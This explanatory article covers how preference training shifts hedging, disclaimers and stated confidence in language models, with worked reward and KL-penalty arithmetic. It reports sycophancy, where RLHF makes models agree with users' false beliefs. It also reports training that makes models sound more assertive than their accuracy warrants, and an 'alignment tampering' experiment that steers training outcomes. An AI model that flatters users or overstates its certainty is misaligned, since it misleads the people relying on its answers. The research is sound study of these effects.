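# How preference training changes hedging, disclaimers and expressed confidence in language models

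## What are hedges, disclaimers and expressed confidence, and how are they counted?

Preference training is the stage in building a chat assistant when developers adjust a language model towards answers that people, or an AI judge, prefer. It affects how answers are worded as well as what they say, including how often they contain "I'm not sure, but", warn the reader to see a doctor, or state a claim without qualification. Some training runs have made models more cautious and others have made them blunter, depending on what the reward favoured.

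### How a chat model is made

Given any stretch of text, a large language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters to improve its predictions. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since both occur in its training text.

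In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers then train the base model on prompts paired with example answers, and it picks up the answers' format and tone, though not exactly. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), a model fine-tuned on essay feedback written by people included a question in 41.5% of its comments, compared with 27% of the human comments in the training data. So even before preference training, a model can use a surface feature more often than the examples it learned from.

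The next step uses preference data, in which each item holds a prompt, two answers and a label for the better one. Reinforcement learning on these labels is called RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) when people supply them and RLAIF when an AI judge does. Some developers skip the judging, as in the essay-feedback study, which treated each human-written answer as better than a model-written one.

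Many pipelines then fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score $r$. Developers usually build it from the SFT model, as *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) did with Llama 3 8B, and adjust it until the scores predict the labels through

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, raters should be equally likely to pick either one. If answer A scores one point higher, they should pick it about 73% of the time. If raters tend to mark hedged answers down, those answers will get lower scores.

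The model being trained, called the policy, then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of the answers that scored well. Algorithms differ in what they compare each score with. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) uses a learned estimate of what the policy usually earns on that prompt, and it limits the size of each update. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples a group of answers to the same prompt, often eight or so, and uses the group's average. Developers often add a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, and they write its strength as β. GRPO can also use an automatic answer checker instead of a reward model, in which case the training doesn't involve anyone's preferences.

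DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains on the stored pairs, without a reward model or fresh answers. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model. It also has a β, and a higher value again keeps the policy closer to the starting model. For example, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reran the recipe for the Allen Institute for AI's open model OLMo 2 1B, with SFT followed by DPO on 378,301 pairs.

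Developers can save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each training stage. Anyone with the checkpoints can look for the stage at which a habit of wording appeared.

### One answer, four wordings

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Mauritania. The first three answers below come from *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), and the fourth follows the same pattern.

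| Form | Answer |
|---|---|
| Plain statement | It's Nouakchott. |
| Strengthener | I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott. |
| Hedge | I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott. |
| Disclaimer | I am an AI model and my information may be out of date. It's Nouakchott. |

A hedge signals uncertainty about a claim, and a strengthener signals certainty about it. Linguists also call them weakeners and boosters. A plain statement has neither, but readers do not take it as neutral. Participants in the same study relied on plain statements nearly as often as on strengtheners. A disclaimer warns about the limits or the source of the answer. "I am not a doctor" is true of every answer a model gives, so it doesn't help a reader judge whether a particular dose is right. A caveat is a disclaimer attached to a single claim.

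A hedged answer still contains an answer that a grader can mark right or wrong, whereas "I don't know" does not. A refusal ("I can't help with that") also withholds the answer, but usually because of a rule about what the model should do, and the model may well be able to produce the information. Published counts sometimes combine these categories. Zhou and colleagues count "I don't know" (804 occurrences) and "I cannot provide a definitive answer" (1,931) as weakeners, so a model that started guessing instead of abstaining would appear to hedge less in their counts.

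The line between hedge and strengthener is also blurry. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the opening words of an answer and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. They said they would rely on it 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's", 72% for "I'm fairly confident it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 44% for "I think it's" and 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's". Any count with only two categories has to put the middle phrases in one of them or leave them out.

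### Wording, stated scores and internal confidence

Expressed confidence is how sure the text sounds, either through its wording or through a stated confidence score, a number the model gives when a user asks how sure it is. Internal confidence is measured from the model's probabilities or from its behaviour over repeated samples. A model might write "I'm fairly sure it's Nouakchott" and add "Confidence: 90%", even though it gave the name a probability of 0.6. The training described above doesn't force these measures to agree.

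One of the two main ways researchers estimate internal confidence is from token probabilities, often through entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many possible next tokens. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found that words such as "wait" and "maybe" in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model appeared at positions with an average entropy of 1.34, about 3.5 times the overall average. This suggests that hedging is linked to internal uncertainty, though entropy at "maybe" also reflects the many ways a sentence can begin.

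The other way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question again. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, sampled more answers to each question and had an AI judge check whether each one contradicted a given sentence. If three of ten answers contradict the sentence, the model's internal confidence in it is 0.7. They then averaged this figure over all the sentences in which a model used a given phrase, such as "I think", and tested how well the average predicted confidence on other questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the averages were off by 0.16 on new questions from the same task and by 0.29 on questions from a different task. So "I think" doesn't correspond to a fixed level of confidence, even when confidence is measured from the model's own answers.

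Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy: of the answers given with 70% confidence, 70% should be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence and computes

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

where group $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $N$ answers, $\text{acc}_m$ is the share of them that are right and $\text{conf}_m$ is their average confidence.

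For example, a model might give 20 answers, 15 with 90% confidence and 5 with 60% confidence. If 12 of the 15 are right (80%), the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10. If 4 of the 5 are right (also 80%), the gap is 0.20. The ECE is the average gap weighted by group size, (15/20 × 0.10) + (5/20 × 0.20) = 0.125. Because ECE uses absolute gaps, it doesn't show that the model was overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second. Comparing average confidence (82.5%) with overall accuracy (80%) would give a gap of only 0.025, because the two errors partly cancel. A low ECE also doesn't mean that a model's confidence helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If the model had given all 20 answers with 80% confidence, its ECE would be zero.

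ECE requires numerical confidence, so it can't be computed directly from words like "probably". Researchers can have readers or an AI judge translate such phrases into percentages, or they can skip the translation and compare accuracy by type of wording. Zhou and colleagues compared accuracy by wording on multiple-choice questions where guessing gives 25%. Answers with a strengthener were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32%. Strengthened answers were more accurate, as they should be, but 53% is too low for wording like "I'm confident".

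### Word lists and AI annotators

Zhou and colleagues built their list of phrases from the models' own output. They put 284 questions to nine models under 49 prompts, read the responses, noted the phrases that marked certainty (strengtheners) or doubt (hedges), and wrote search patterns to catch them. They then checked 100 random matches by hand. After six rounds of this, the patterns were over 90% accurate, and the list contained 76 strengtheners and 105 hedges.

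Phrase searches can miscount negated expressions. "Completely certain" is one of models' most common strengtheners and "not completely certain" is one of their most common hedges, but a careless search for the first also finds the second. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), which studies how models explain their verdicts on everyday quarrels, discards a match if "not", "never" or a similar word occurs within the three tokens before it. This stops "not clearly" from counting as a strengthener, but does not count it as a hedge either. The filter also misses "I would not go so far as to say definitely", because the "not" is more than three tokens before "definitely".

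Their summary figure is net stance:

$$\text{Net stance} = \frac{\text{strengtheners} - \text{hedges}}{\text{words}} \times 100$$

An 80-word explanation with one strengthener and three hedges scores −2.5. Explanations under 20 words are excluded because a single "perhaps" would greatly change the score.

The number of hedges counted in a text depends on which words are on the list. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training models to reason towards the best explanation, counts "approximately", "often" and "typically" as uncertainty markers. By its rule, "The journey typically takes approximately two hours" contains two markers, while by van Nuenen and Sachdeva's list it contains none. Neither count is exactly wrong, but the two are not comparable.

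AI annotators avoid some of this because they can use the whole sentence as context. Liu and Cohan had a small Gemini model extract the marker from each sentence, and treated "no hedge" as a separate category. On 300 samples that they checked by hand, the model's precision (the share of the markers it extracted that were genuine) was 0.97 and its recall (the share of genuine markers that it found) was 1.0.

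Kim and colleagues used both methods on reasoning traces, the text some models write to work through a problem before answering. They compared a base model with one trained by GRPO and one trained by self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the output it produces when it can see the solution. The GPT-5.4 annotator counted an average of 21.4 uncertainty expressions per response for the base model, 24.4 after GRPO and 9.2 after self-distillation. A list of ten words showed changes in the same directions for their 7-billion-parameter model, but its counts were much higher, at about 180 markers per response before training. The annotator's counts also depend on its prompt, which excluded phrases such as "if x = 0, then".

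### Where counts go wrong

Some errors come from words with two meanings. "May" is on van Nuenen and Sachdeva's hedge list, but in "You may apply after six months" it grants permission. They concede that their method treats all senses of a word alike. Their matching also ignores capitals, so the month of May would count as a hedge. The disclaimer in the table above has the same problem, because "may be out of date" would count as a hedge on a claim that the model stated flatly. Checking uses by hand helps avoid such errors. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva considered "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" as hedges, but dropped all three after checking 200 uses and finding none that expressed doubt.

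Differences in response length cause larger errors. Kim and colleagues compared a model's ordinary reasoning on maths problems with its reasoning when the prompt included the solution. The ordinary responses averaged 13,054 tokens and 182.5 markers, while the guided ones averaged 1,873 tokens and 8.8 markers. Markers per response fell by a factor of 21, but markers per thousand tokens fell by a factor of three, from 14.0 to 4.7, because the guided responses were also much shorter.

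The share of answers with at least one hedge also depends on answer length. If each sentence has a 5% chance of containing a hedge, 19% of four-sentence answers and 64% of twenty-sentence answers will contain one, even though the model hedges at the same rate per sentence. Rates per 100 words have the opposite problem and can make long answers look less hedged than they are. A model that opens with "I'm not sure, but" and then adds three paragraphs of detail has a low rate, although the opening hedge covers everything after it. It makes sense to report both figures, along with the average answer length.

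### Comparing checkpoints

To show that a training stage changed hedging, a researcher has to keep the rest of the set-up the same, especially the prompts. When Zhou and colleagues asked a bare question, only 5% of answers contained any marker of certainty or doubt, compared with 65% when the prompt asked for one. Smaller changes to the prompt also matter. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found less hedging when they retold the same quarrel in the third person. *Not X, but When* (2026), a study of a stock construction in Mandarin, is a good template. It gave the same 1,061 prompts to 12 checkpoints from five model families, some straight from pretraining, some after SFT and some after DPO. It then counted the construction per 10,000 characters, with human writing as a reference.

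The counting method, including the version of any AI annotator, also has to stay the same and cover the vocabulary of every checkpoint. Kim and colleagues found that "maybe" is the most common uncertainty marker in the reasoning of Qwen models, and "perhaps" in that of OLMo models. If training moved a model from one word to the other, a word list that included only the first could make hedging appear to fall when it hadn't.

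Kim and colleagues also checked for general drift in word frequency. The average word's frequency barely changed after training, while the frequencies of hedging words shifted up to 30 or 40 times as much. This comparison somewhat overstates the result, since most words in any vocabulary are rare and their frequencies have little room to move. Comparing hedging words with common words of similar frequency would be fairer.

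Hedging should fall as a model becomes more accurate. In the experiment with the supplied solutions, the average score rose from 0.30 to 0.98 while the markers disappeared, and a model with the solution in its prompt has less to be unsure about. Suppose one checkpoint gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and hedges on 24 of those, and a later one gets 20 wrong and hedges on 12. The number of hedged wrong answers has halved, but both checkpoints hedge on 60% of their errors. The useful figures are the share of right answers and the hedging rate among right and wrong answers separately.

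It is less common to repeat training with different random seeds or to test whether the counted words have any effect. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* notes that its single run per configuration gives no estimate of how much results vary between seeds, so a small shift in one run may be noise. Word counts also don't show whether the words affect a model's reasoning. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), which follows "wait" and similar words through the training of reasoning models, tests this by inserting the words into the text at every checkpoint, with neutral filler as a control.

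## How does a small reward preference become a large change in wording?

Optimisation amplifies mild preferences. Suppose a model hedges in 30% of its answers after supervised fine-tuning and in about 5% after preference training. The raters may have picked the unhedged answer only 62% of the time. How much the preference is amplified depends mainly on the strength of the KL penalty.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

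With a KL penalty, the quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi$ is the policy and $y$ runs over the possible answers to a prompt. The KL term is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge.

Take a prompt with only two possible answers, one hedged and one not. Let $h_0$ be the starting share of hedged answers and $h$ the share after training. Apart from a constant, the average reward is $h\,\Delta r$, so the quantity to maximise becomes

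$$h\,\Delta r-\beta\left[h\ln\frac{h}{h_0}+(1-h)\ln\frac{1-h}{1-h_0}\right]$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $h$ to zero gives

$$\ln\frac{h}{1-h}=\ln\frac{h_0}{1-h_0}+\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

As the probability of the hedged answer rises, expected reward increases at a constant rate, Δr, the difference in reward between the hedged and unhedged answers. The penalty for moving away from the original model increases at a rate of β times the change in the log-odds of hedging so far. The best policy is where these two rates are equal. At that point the log-odds have changed by Δr/β, so training has multiplied the odds of hedging by exp(Δr/β).

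With a starting share of 30%, the odds of hedging are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43.

| Δr | β | Odds multiplied by | Hedged share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.135 | 5.5% |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0067 | 0.3% |
| +0.5 | 0.25 | 7.4 | 76% |

The sign of Δr determines whether the share rises or falls, and for a given Δr, β determines how far it moves. The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

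For any number of answers, the best policy gives each answer $y$ a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this form to study models that agree with a user's false beliefs, though its β is the inverse of the one here. When answers within a group score differently, the best policy multiplies the odds of hedging by the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the hedged answers divided by the same average over the unhedged ones, with both averages taken under $\pi_0$. This factor equals $\exp(\Delta r/\beta)$ if the two groups' score distributions differ only by a shift of $\Delta r$.

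A reward gap of 0.5 corresponds to raters choosing the higher-scored answer 62% of the time, or odds of 1.65 to 1. Dividing the gap by β raises those odds to the power 1/β, which gives 7.4 to 1 at β = 0.25 and 148 to 1 at β = 0.1. The policy's odds after training are this result multiplied by its starting odds. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that even at β = 1, which leaves the raters' odds unchanged, the policy matches the raters' preferences only if it started out giving both answers equal probability.

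Much weaker preferences also have visible effects. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that distressed raters may judge answers differently, and calculate the effect of a shift in the raters' choices from 50% to 53%. They have not measured such a shift, but the arithmetic holds whatever its cause. A 53% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.12. With β = 0.1, a gap of that size against hedging would cut the share of hedged answers from 30% to 11%.

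The effect is also limited by how often the model hedged before preference training. If it never hedged on a prompt, the probability stays at zero whatever it is multiplied by. A model that hedged 1% of the time needs a Δr/β of about 4.6 to reach 50%.

### The path during training

The formula gives the end point but not how the share gets there. The simplest path is under natural-gradient updates without the penalty. A natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much the output probabilities change, whereas an ordinary gradient measures it by how much the parameters change. With natural gradients, each step multiplies an answer's probability by exp(step size × reward) and rescales the total to one, a form that appears in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025). The odds of hedging change by the same factor at every step of a given size, so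 the log-odds move in a straight line:

$$\ln\frac{h(t)}{1-h(t)}=\ln\frac{h_0}{1-h_0}+\Delta r\,t$$

Here $t$ is the sum of the step sizes so far. The log-odds change linearly with $t$, so the share of answers follows an S-curve. For example, if a disclaimer starts in 1% of answers and adds 0.5 to the reward, it will be in 7% of answers at $t=4$, 36% at $t=8$, 80% at $t=12$ and 97% at $t=16$. A developer who checked only at $t=4$ would see a small effect.

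Without the penalty, the share keeps moving towards 0% or 100%, so stopping early has the same effect as a penalty. At $t=4$, the 30% share with Δr = −0.5 has fallen to 5.5%, the same share it would settle at with β = 0.25. With the penalty, the log-odds change at a rate of Δr minus β times the distance already covered, so they slow down and settle at a distance of Δr/β from the start. At β = 0.25, they cover half of that distance by about $t=2.8$.

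Practical algorithms roughly follow this path. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that PPO with a KL penalty is approximately a natural-gradient method. In *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, a theory paper on training with automatic answer checkers, Liu (2026) found that simulated GRPO runs stayed within 0.0003 of the ideal path in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any set of outcomes). That simulation tracks only a handful of solution strategies, so it is far simpler than a language model with billions of parameters.

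### What real runs add

Ordinary gradients depart from the straight line because they change an answer's score inside the model in proportion to its current probability, so rare wordings move slowly. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that this can take training far from the ideal path. A common, fairly good answer can gain probability faster than a rare, better one and displace it. In their example, the starting model gives the best answer at least one time in six, yet that answer's probability falls almost to zero while the average reward rises. Recovery then takes exponentially many steps, even with a KL penalty and no sampling noise. In principle, a carefully hedged answer that raters liked best could disappear this way if the model seldom wrote it.

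Their remedy is to reset the reference regularly, so the penalty applies to the distance from a recent policy instead of the original model. β then no longer limits the total change in wording, because each round multiplies the odds of hedging by exp(Δr/β) again. With Δr = −0.5 and β = 0.25, three complete rounds take the hedged share from 30% to 5.5%, then 0.8%, then 0.1%.

Sampling adds noise, especially for rare wordings. If 1% of answers contain a certain disclaimer, 92% of GRPO groups of eight will contain none, and those groups give no information about whether raters like it. Chance therefore strongly affects whether a rare phrase becomes common.

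The reward gap also varies by prompt. Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Hedging might well show the same mixture. Suppose hedging raises reward by 0.5 on the 20% of prompts that are medical and lowers it by 0.3 on the others, an average change of −0.14. A policy that could set its hedging separately for each prompt would hedge more on medical questions, while a policy with a single hedging habit would hedge less on all questions, including medical ones. Liu's model assumes shared habits like this, and the average reward across prompts determines which ones grow. A real language model falls somewhere between these cases, because it uses the same parameters for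 every answer but can also respond to the topic.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how such a preference spread. The company had trained its models for an optional "Nerdy" personality, using a reward that tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward scored these answers higher than answers to the same problem without those words. The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt. OpenAI also found many such words in the supervised fine-tuning data for a later model, GPT-5.5. It describes a loop in which model-written answers that contain the habit become training examples, and the next model starts with more of it. In terms of the formula, the loop raises $h_0$ before the next round of rewards. Nothing in the account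 is specific to creature words, so a stock disclaimer could spread in the same way.

### Best-of-n selection and DPO

Best-of-n selection produces the same effect without any training. A developer samples $n$ answers from the model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. If every unhedged answer outscores every hedged one, the selected answer is hedged only when all $n$ samples are. When 30% of the model's answers are hedged, selecting from four samples reduces that share to 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.8%.

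In practice, the scores of hedged and unhedged answers overlap, which weakens the effect. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, and hedged answers average half a standard deviation lower, choosing the best of four samples cuts the hedged share from 30% to about 20%. Best-of-$n$ uses only the order of the scores, so rescaling the reward changes nothing. Increasing $n$ has a similar effect to lowering β.

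Shapira and colleagues used best-of-n to test whether the sign of the gap predicts the direction of change. They sorted prompts by whether the reward, averaged over another model's answers, favoured agreement or correction. As $n$ grew, agreement with the user's mistake became more common on prompts where the reward favoured it and less common on the others. This supports the sign rule for agreement with real reward models, but the experiment did not test hedging.

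DPO inherits the preference through its loss. For a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)/\pi_0(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)/\pi_0(y_l)}\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The fraction is the factor by which training has raised the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one, and $u$ is its logarithm. If raters prefer the unhedged answer 62% of the time, the average loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta u)=0.62$, which means $u=0.5/\beta$. At β = 0.25 this gives $u=2$, and the hedged share again falls from 30% to 5.5%.

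If the data always mark the unhedged answer as better, the loss has no minimum, and the odds of an unhedged answer keep rising until training stops. This can happen when developers skip judging the answers, as in the essay-feedback study. Any consistent difference in hedging between the human-written and model-written answers would then look like a unanimous preference.

The reward gap follows the average log-odds of the raters' choices, so the answer that wins most pairs doesn't always get the higher reward. For example, raters might prefer the unhedged answer by 55 to 45 in 80% of the pairs for a prompt, but prefer the hedged one by 95 to 5 in the rest, perhaps because the blunt answer there is dangerous. The average log-odds then favour hedging by 0.43.

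### When hedges come with longer or better answers

Δr compares the hedged and unhedged answers that a model writes, and these may differ in more than the hedge. Raters might be rewarding length, accuracy or politeness that happens to accompany the hedge.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, built an extreme version of this problem. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that, on prompts containing "can you", it wrote either good answers that mentioned "AI" or poor answers that didn't. They had GPT-4.1 rank the model's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained on the resulting pairs. On the evaluation prompts, the share of answers containing "AI" rose from 19% to 100% under both PPO and DPO, and from 20% to 60% under best-of-16. Yet when two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. The share also rose under best-of-n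 selection with four outside reward models that scored answers containing "AI" lower when the content was similar.

When the quality difference was small, best-of-16 still raised the share from 11% to 33%. When there was no difference, the share no longer rose. The experiment used a deliberately constructed correlation, and whether ordinary training produces one this strong is an open question.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, found a similar effect with a phrase that was not itself rewarded. They trained Gemma 3 1B to begin about half its answers with "I am Alice" and half with "I am Bob". As Alice, it answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and as Bob it did the opposite. After reinforcement learning on questions labelled A that rewarded only correct answers, the model began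 almost every answer with "I am Alice". Its accuracy on the B questions fell from 40% to zero, although they differed from the A questions only in their label.

With length, the direction of change can even depend on how hard one optimises. Suppose a reward model deducts 0.1 for a hedge and adds 0.5 for a long answer. In the starting model, 90% of hedged answers are long but only 20% of unhedged ones. The gap is then −0.1 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.2) = +0.25, so hedging should rise even though the reward model penalises hedges. Applying $e^{r/\beta}$ to all four kinds of answer gives:

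| β | Hedged share |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 30% |
| 1 | 35% |
| 0.25 | 46% |
| 0.1 | 41% |
| 0.05 | 21% |
| 0.02 | 1% |

Light optimisation favours long answers, most of which are hedged, but strong optimisation favours long answers without a hedge, which score highest. The simple formula exp(Δr/β) predicts 84% at β = 0.1 because it ignores the differences in score within each group. Shapira and colleagues make the more general point that, as optimisation gets stronger, a few very high-scoring answers can reverse the direction of the change.

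Scoring the same answer with and without "I'm not sure, but" would reveal the reward model's deduction of 0.1 for hedging. Predicting how the policy will change also requires the scores of answers that the policy itself writes.

### Right and wrong answers need opposite gaps

A reward that favours or penalises every hedge equally cannot make hedging more informative. Suppose a model hedges on 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. With a reward gap of Δr = −0.5 for both groups and β = 0.25, it would hedge on only 17% of wrong answers and 3% of right ones. The odds of hedging would still be six times higher for a wrong answer than for a right one, but five in six wrong answers would have no hedge. If the gap were +0.5 for wrong answers and −0.5 for right ones, the model would hedge on 92% of wrong answers and 3% of right ones.

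These figures assume that the policy can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, which it can do only in part. If a model has a probability $q$ of being right, and a hedge earns $a$ on a wrong answer and loses $b$ on a right one, the expected gap is

$$\Delta r = a(1-q)-bq$$

This is positive when $q$ is below $a/(a+b)$. With equal stakes, hedging pays below 50% confidence. With $a=0.75$ and $b=0.25$, it pays below 75%.

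Whoever supplies the preferences must also be able to recognise a wrong answer. If a rater can't check the capital of Mauritania, "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" and "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouadhibou" look equally good, so the rater's preference between hedged and confident wording can't reverse depending on whether the answer is correct.

### Why a small judge bias matters more in training than in rankings

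Developers often use the same kind of judge to rank finished models and to supply training preferences. A bias that has little effect on rankings can still have a large effect in training. Suppose a judge deducts 0.1 from every hedged answer. If model A hedges in 30% of its answers and model B in 20%, the bias lowers A's average score relative to B's by only 0.01. If A's answers are otherwise 0.2 better on average, A still ranks higher.

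In training, the judge compares answers from the same model to the same prompt. The answers also differ in quality, but unless those differences are correlated with hedging, they cancel out over many comparisons and the deduction for hedging remains. Collecting more labels doesn't remove this bias. It only makes the reward model's estimate of the biased preference more precise. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show that if 20% of labels come from raters whose preference has shifted by 15 percentage points, the overall preference shifts by 3 points however many labels there are.

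With β = 0.05, the 0.1 deduction multiplies model A's odds of hedging by exp(−2), so its hedged share falls from 30% to 5.5%. This removes more than four-fifths of the hedges but raises the judge's average score for A by only about 0.025, which would barely show in a ranking.

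## Do human raters, and reward models trained on their choices, penalise uncertainty?

In public preference data, raters score hedged answers slightly lower. Reward models penalise them much more consistently, even when the hedge is attached to a wrong answer and should raise its score. Some of the human penalty may be fair, because hedged answers are wrong more often.

### Four public preference datasets

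Zhou and colleagues searched four public datasets for the hedges and strengtheners on their list. Two came from OpenAI (answers based on web searches, and summaries) and one from Anthropic (conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness). The fourth was a set of synthetic instruction pairs. They chose these datasets because OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, had trained a widely used reward model on them.

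| Wording | Share of chosen answers | Share of rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Both kinds of phrase were more common in the losing answers. When only one answer in a pair contained a hedge, that answer won at most 47% of the time (4.47 out of 4.47 + 5.02), and less often if some pairs had hedges in both answers.

The pairwise comparisons showed a similar pattern. Raters chose plain text 9% more often than text with a strengthener. They chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than text with a strengthener. Zhou and colleagues had expected raters to favour strengtheners, but concluded that raters have a bias against hedges and none towards certainty. The evidence for the lack of a bias towards certainty is stronger, since raters preferred plain text to strengtheners by as much as they preferred it to hedges.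 The only sign of a particular bias against hedges is that raters also preferred strengtheners to them.

A policy trained on these preferences should therefore move towards plain statements rather than phrases like "I'm 100% certain". It could still sound more confident to readers, who rely on plain statements about as much as on statements that express certainty.

The penalty for hedging is small, but optimisation can amplify its effect. If "9% less often" means that hedged answers win 45.5% of comparisons and unhedged answers win 54.5%, the reward gap is 0.18. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, that gap could cut the share of hedged answers from 30% to under 7%.

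These percentages are rough for several reasons. The phrase list came from chat models answering multiple-choice questions in 2023, so it may miss the ways people hedge in summaries and conversations. It also includes "I don't know", so some of the penalty falls on answers that withheld information. Some labels in the synthetic dataset may not reflect a person's choice. The three pairwise figures also fit together poorly. If each kind of wording had a single fixed score, the other two results would imply that hedges lose to plain text by about 17 points. They lost by 9, probably because each comparison uses different pairs, whose answers also differ in other ways.

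### Are hedged answers simply worse?

Raters may be penalising errors rather than hedging itself. In the multiple-choice test by Zhou and colleagues, hedged answers were right less often than confidently worded ones (32% against 53%), so raters who reward accuracy would reject hedged answers more often even if they had no objection to hedging.

Suppose a rater ignores wording, always picks a right answer over a wrong one, and chooses at random when both are right or both are wrong. With those accuracy rates, only the hedged answer is right in 15% of pairs, and only the strengthened answer is right in 36%. The hedged answer would then win 39.5% of the time and lose by 21 points. The observed difference was 8 points, which a rater with no dislike of hedging would produce by picking the right answer in 69% of the pairs where only one is right.

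So the dataset figures alone can't show that raters dislike hedges. But this calculation doesn't show that raters are indifferent to them either, because the accuracy rates come from exam questions with prompts that asked for a level of certainty, while many preference pairs are summaries or conversations with no single right answer.

Wording can also affect which errors people notice. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) asked people to annotate errors in generated outputs that varied in assertiveness and complexity, and found that assertiveness confounded the annotations. A rater who reports more errors in a hedged answer may therefore be reacting partly to the hedge. People also preferred the more assertive outputs, and their overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual errors and inconsistency. The paper describes its evidence that RLHF then makes models more assertive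 as preliminary.

That result is compatible with the finding that raters don't favour strengtheners such as "I'm certain", because a text can sound assertive just by having no hedges.

When asked which answer is better, raters may also be choosing the one they would act on. Participants in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues seldom relied on hedged answers, which was a sensible response to a warning of doubt. But if raters judge answers by whether they would act on them, the hedged answer will lose even when its hedge was appropriate.

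*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extends the study of reliance beyond English. Its annotators scored how certain each response sounded on a scale from 1 to 7, and individual annotators agreed with the category label 79% to 93% of the time, which suggests that people agree fairly well about what sounds certain. However, the paper measures reliance rather than preference, so it does not show which of two answers the same people would prefer.

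A researcher can separate the two explanations by keeping the answer fixed and changing only the hedge, so that both versions are equally accurate.

| Comparison | Raters care only about accuracy | Raters also dislike hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged answer against a different, plain answer | Hedged answer loses more often | Hedged answer loses more often |
| Same right answer, with and without a hedge | Tie | Plain version wins |
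| Same wrong answer, with and without a hedge | Tie | Plain version wins |
| Hedged right answer against a plain wrong one | Hedged answer wins | Hedged answer sometimes loses |

Ordinary preference data consist mostly of pairs like those in the top row, where both explanations predict the same result. Pairs in which both responses give the same wrong answer are the most informative, because a rater who values calibration would choose the hedged version.

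However, a rater who can't check an answer may reasonably treat a hedge as a sign that the answer is wrong. Hedged answers would then lose comparisons that were predicted to be ties. This penalty should disappear when the rater can tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Scores from an older reward model

Zhou and colleagues also tested the OpenAssistant reward model directly on 183 question-answer pairs. The questions took the form "What is the capital of X?", and the answers were built from 30 common phrases, such as "I think it's".

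| Wording | Average reward | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 4.03 | 86% |
| Strengthener | 0.82 | 89% |
| Hedge | −1.86 | 9.5% |

The reward model and the people agreed about hedges but not about strengtheners. People relied on statements with strengtheners as much as on plain statements, but the reward model scored the ones with strengtheners 3.2 points lower.

These gaps are far larger than those in the datasets. Under the formula used to train reward models, the 5.9-point gap between plain statements and hedges implies that raters would choose the plain statement 99.7% of the time. In the actual pairs, the plain text won by only 9%.

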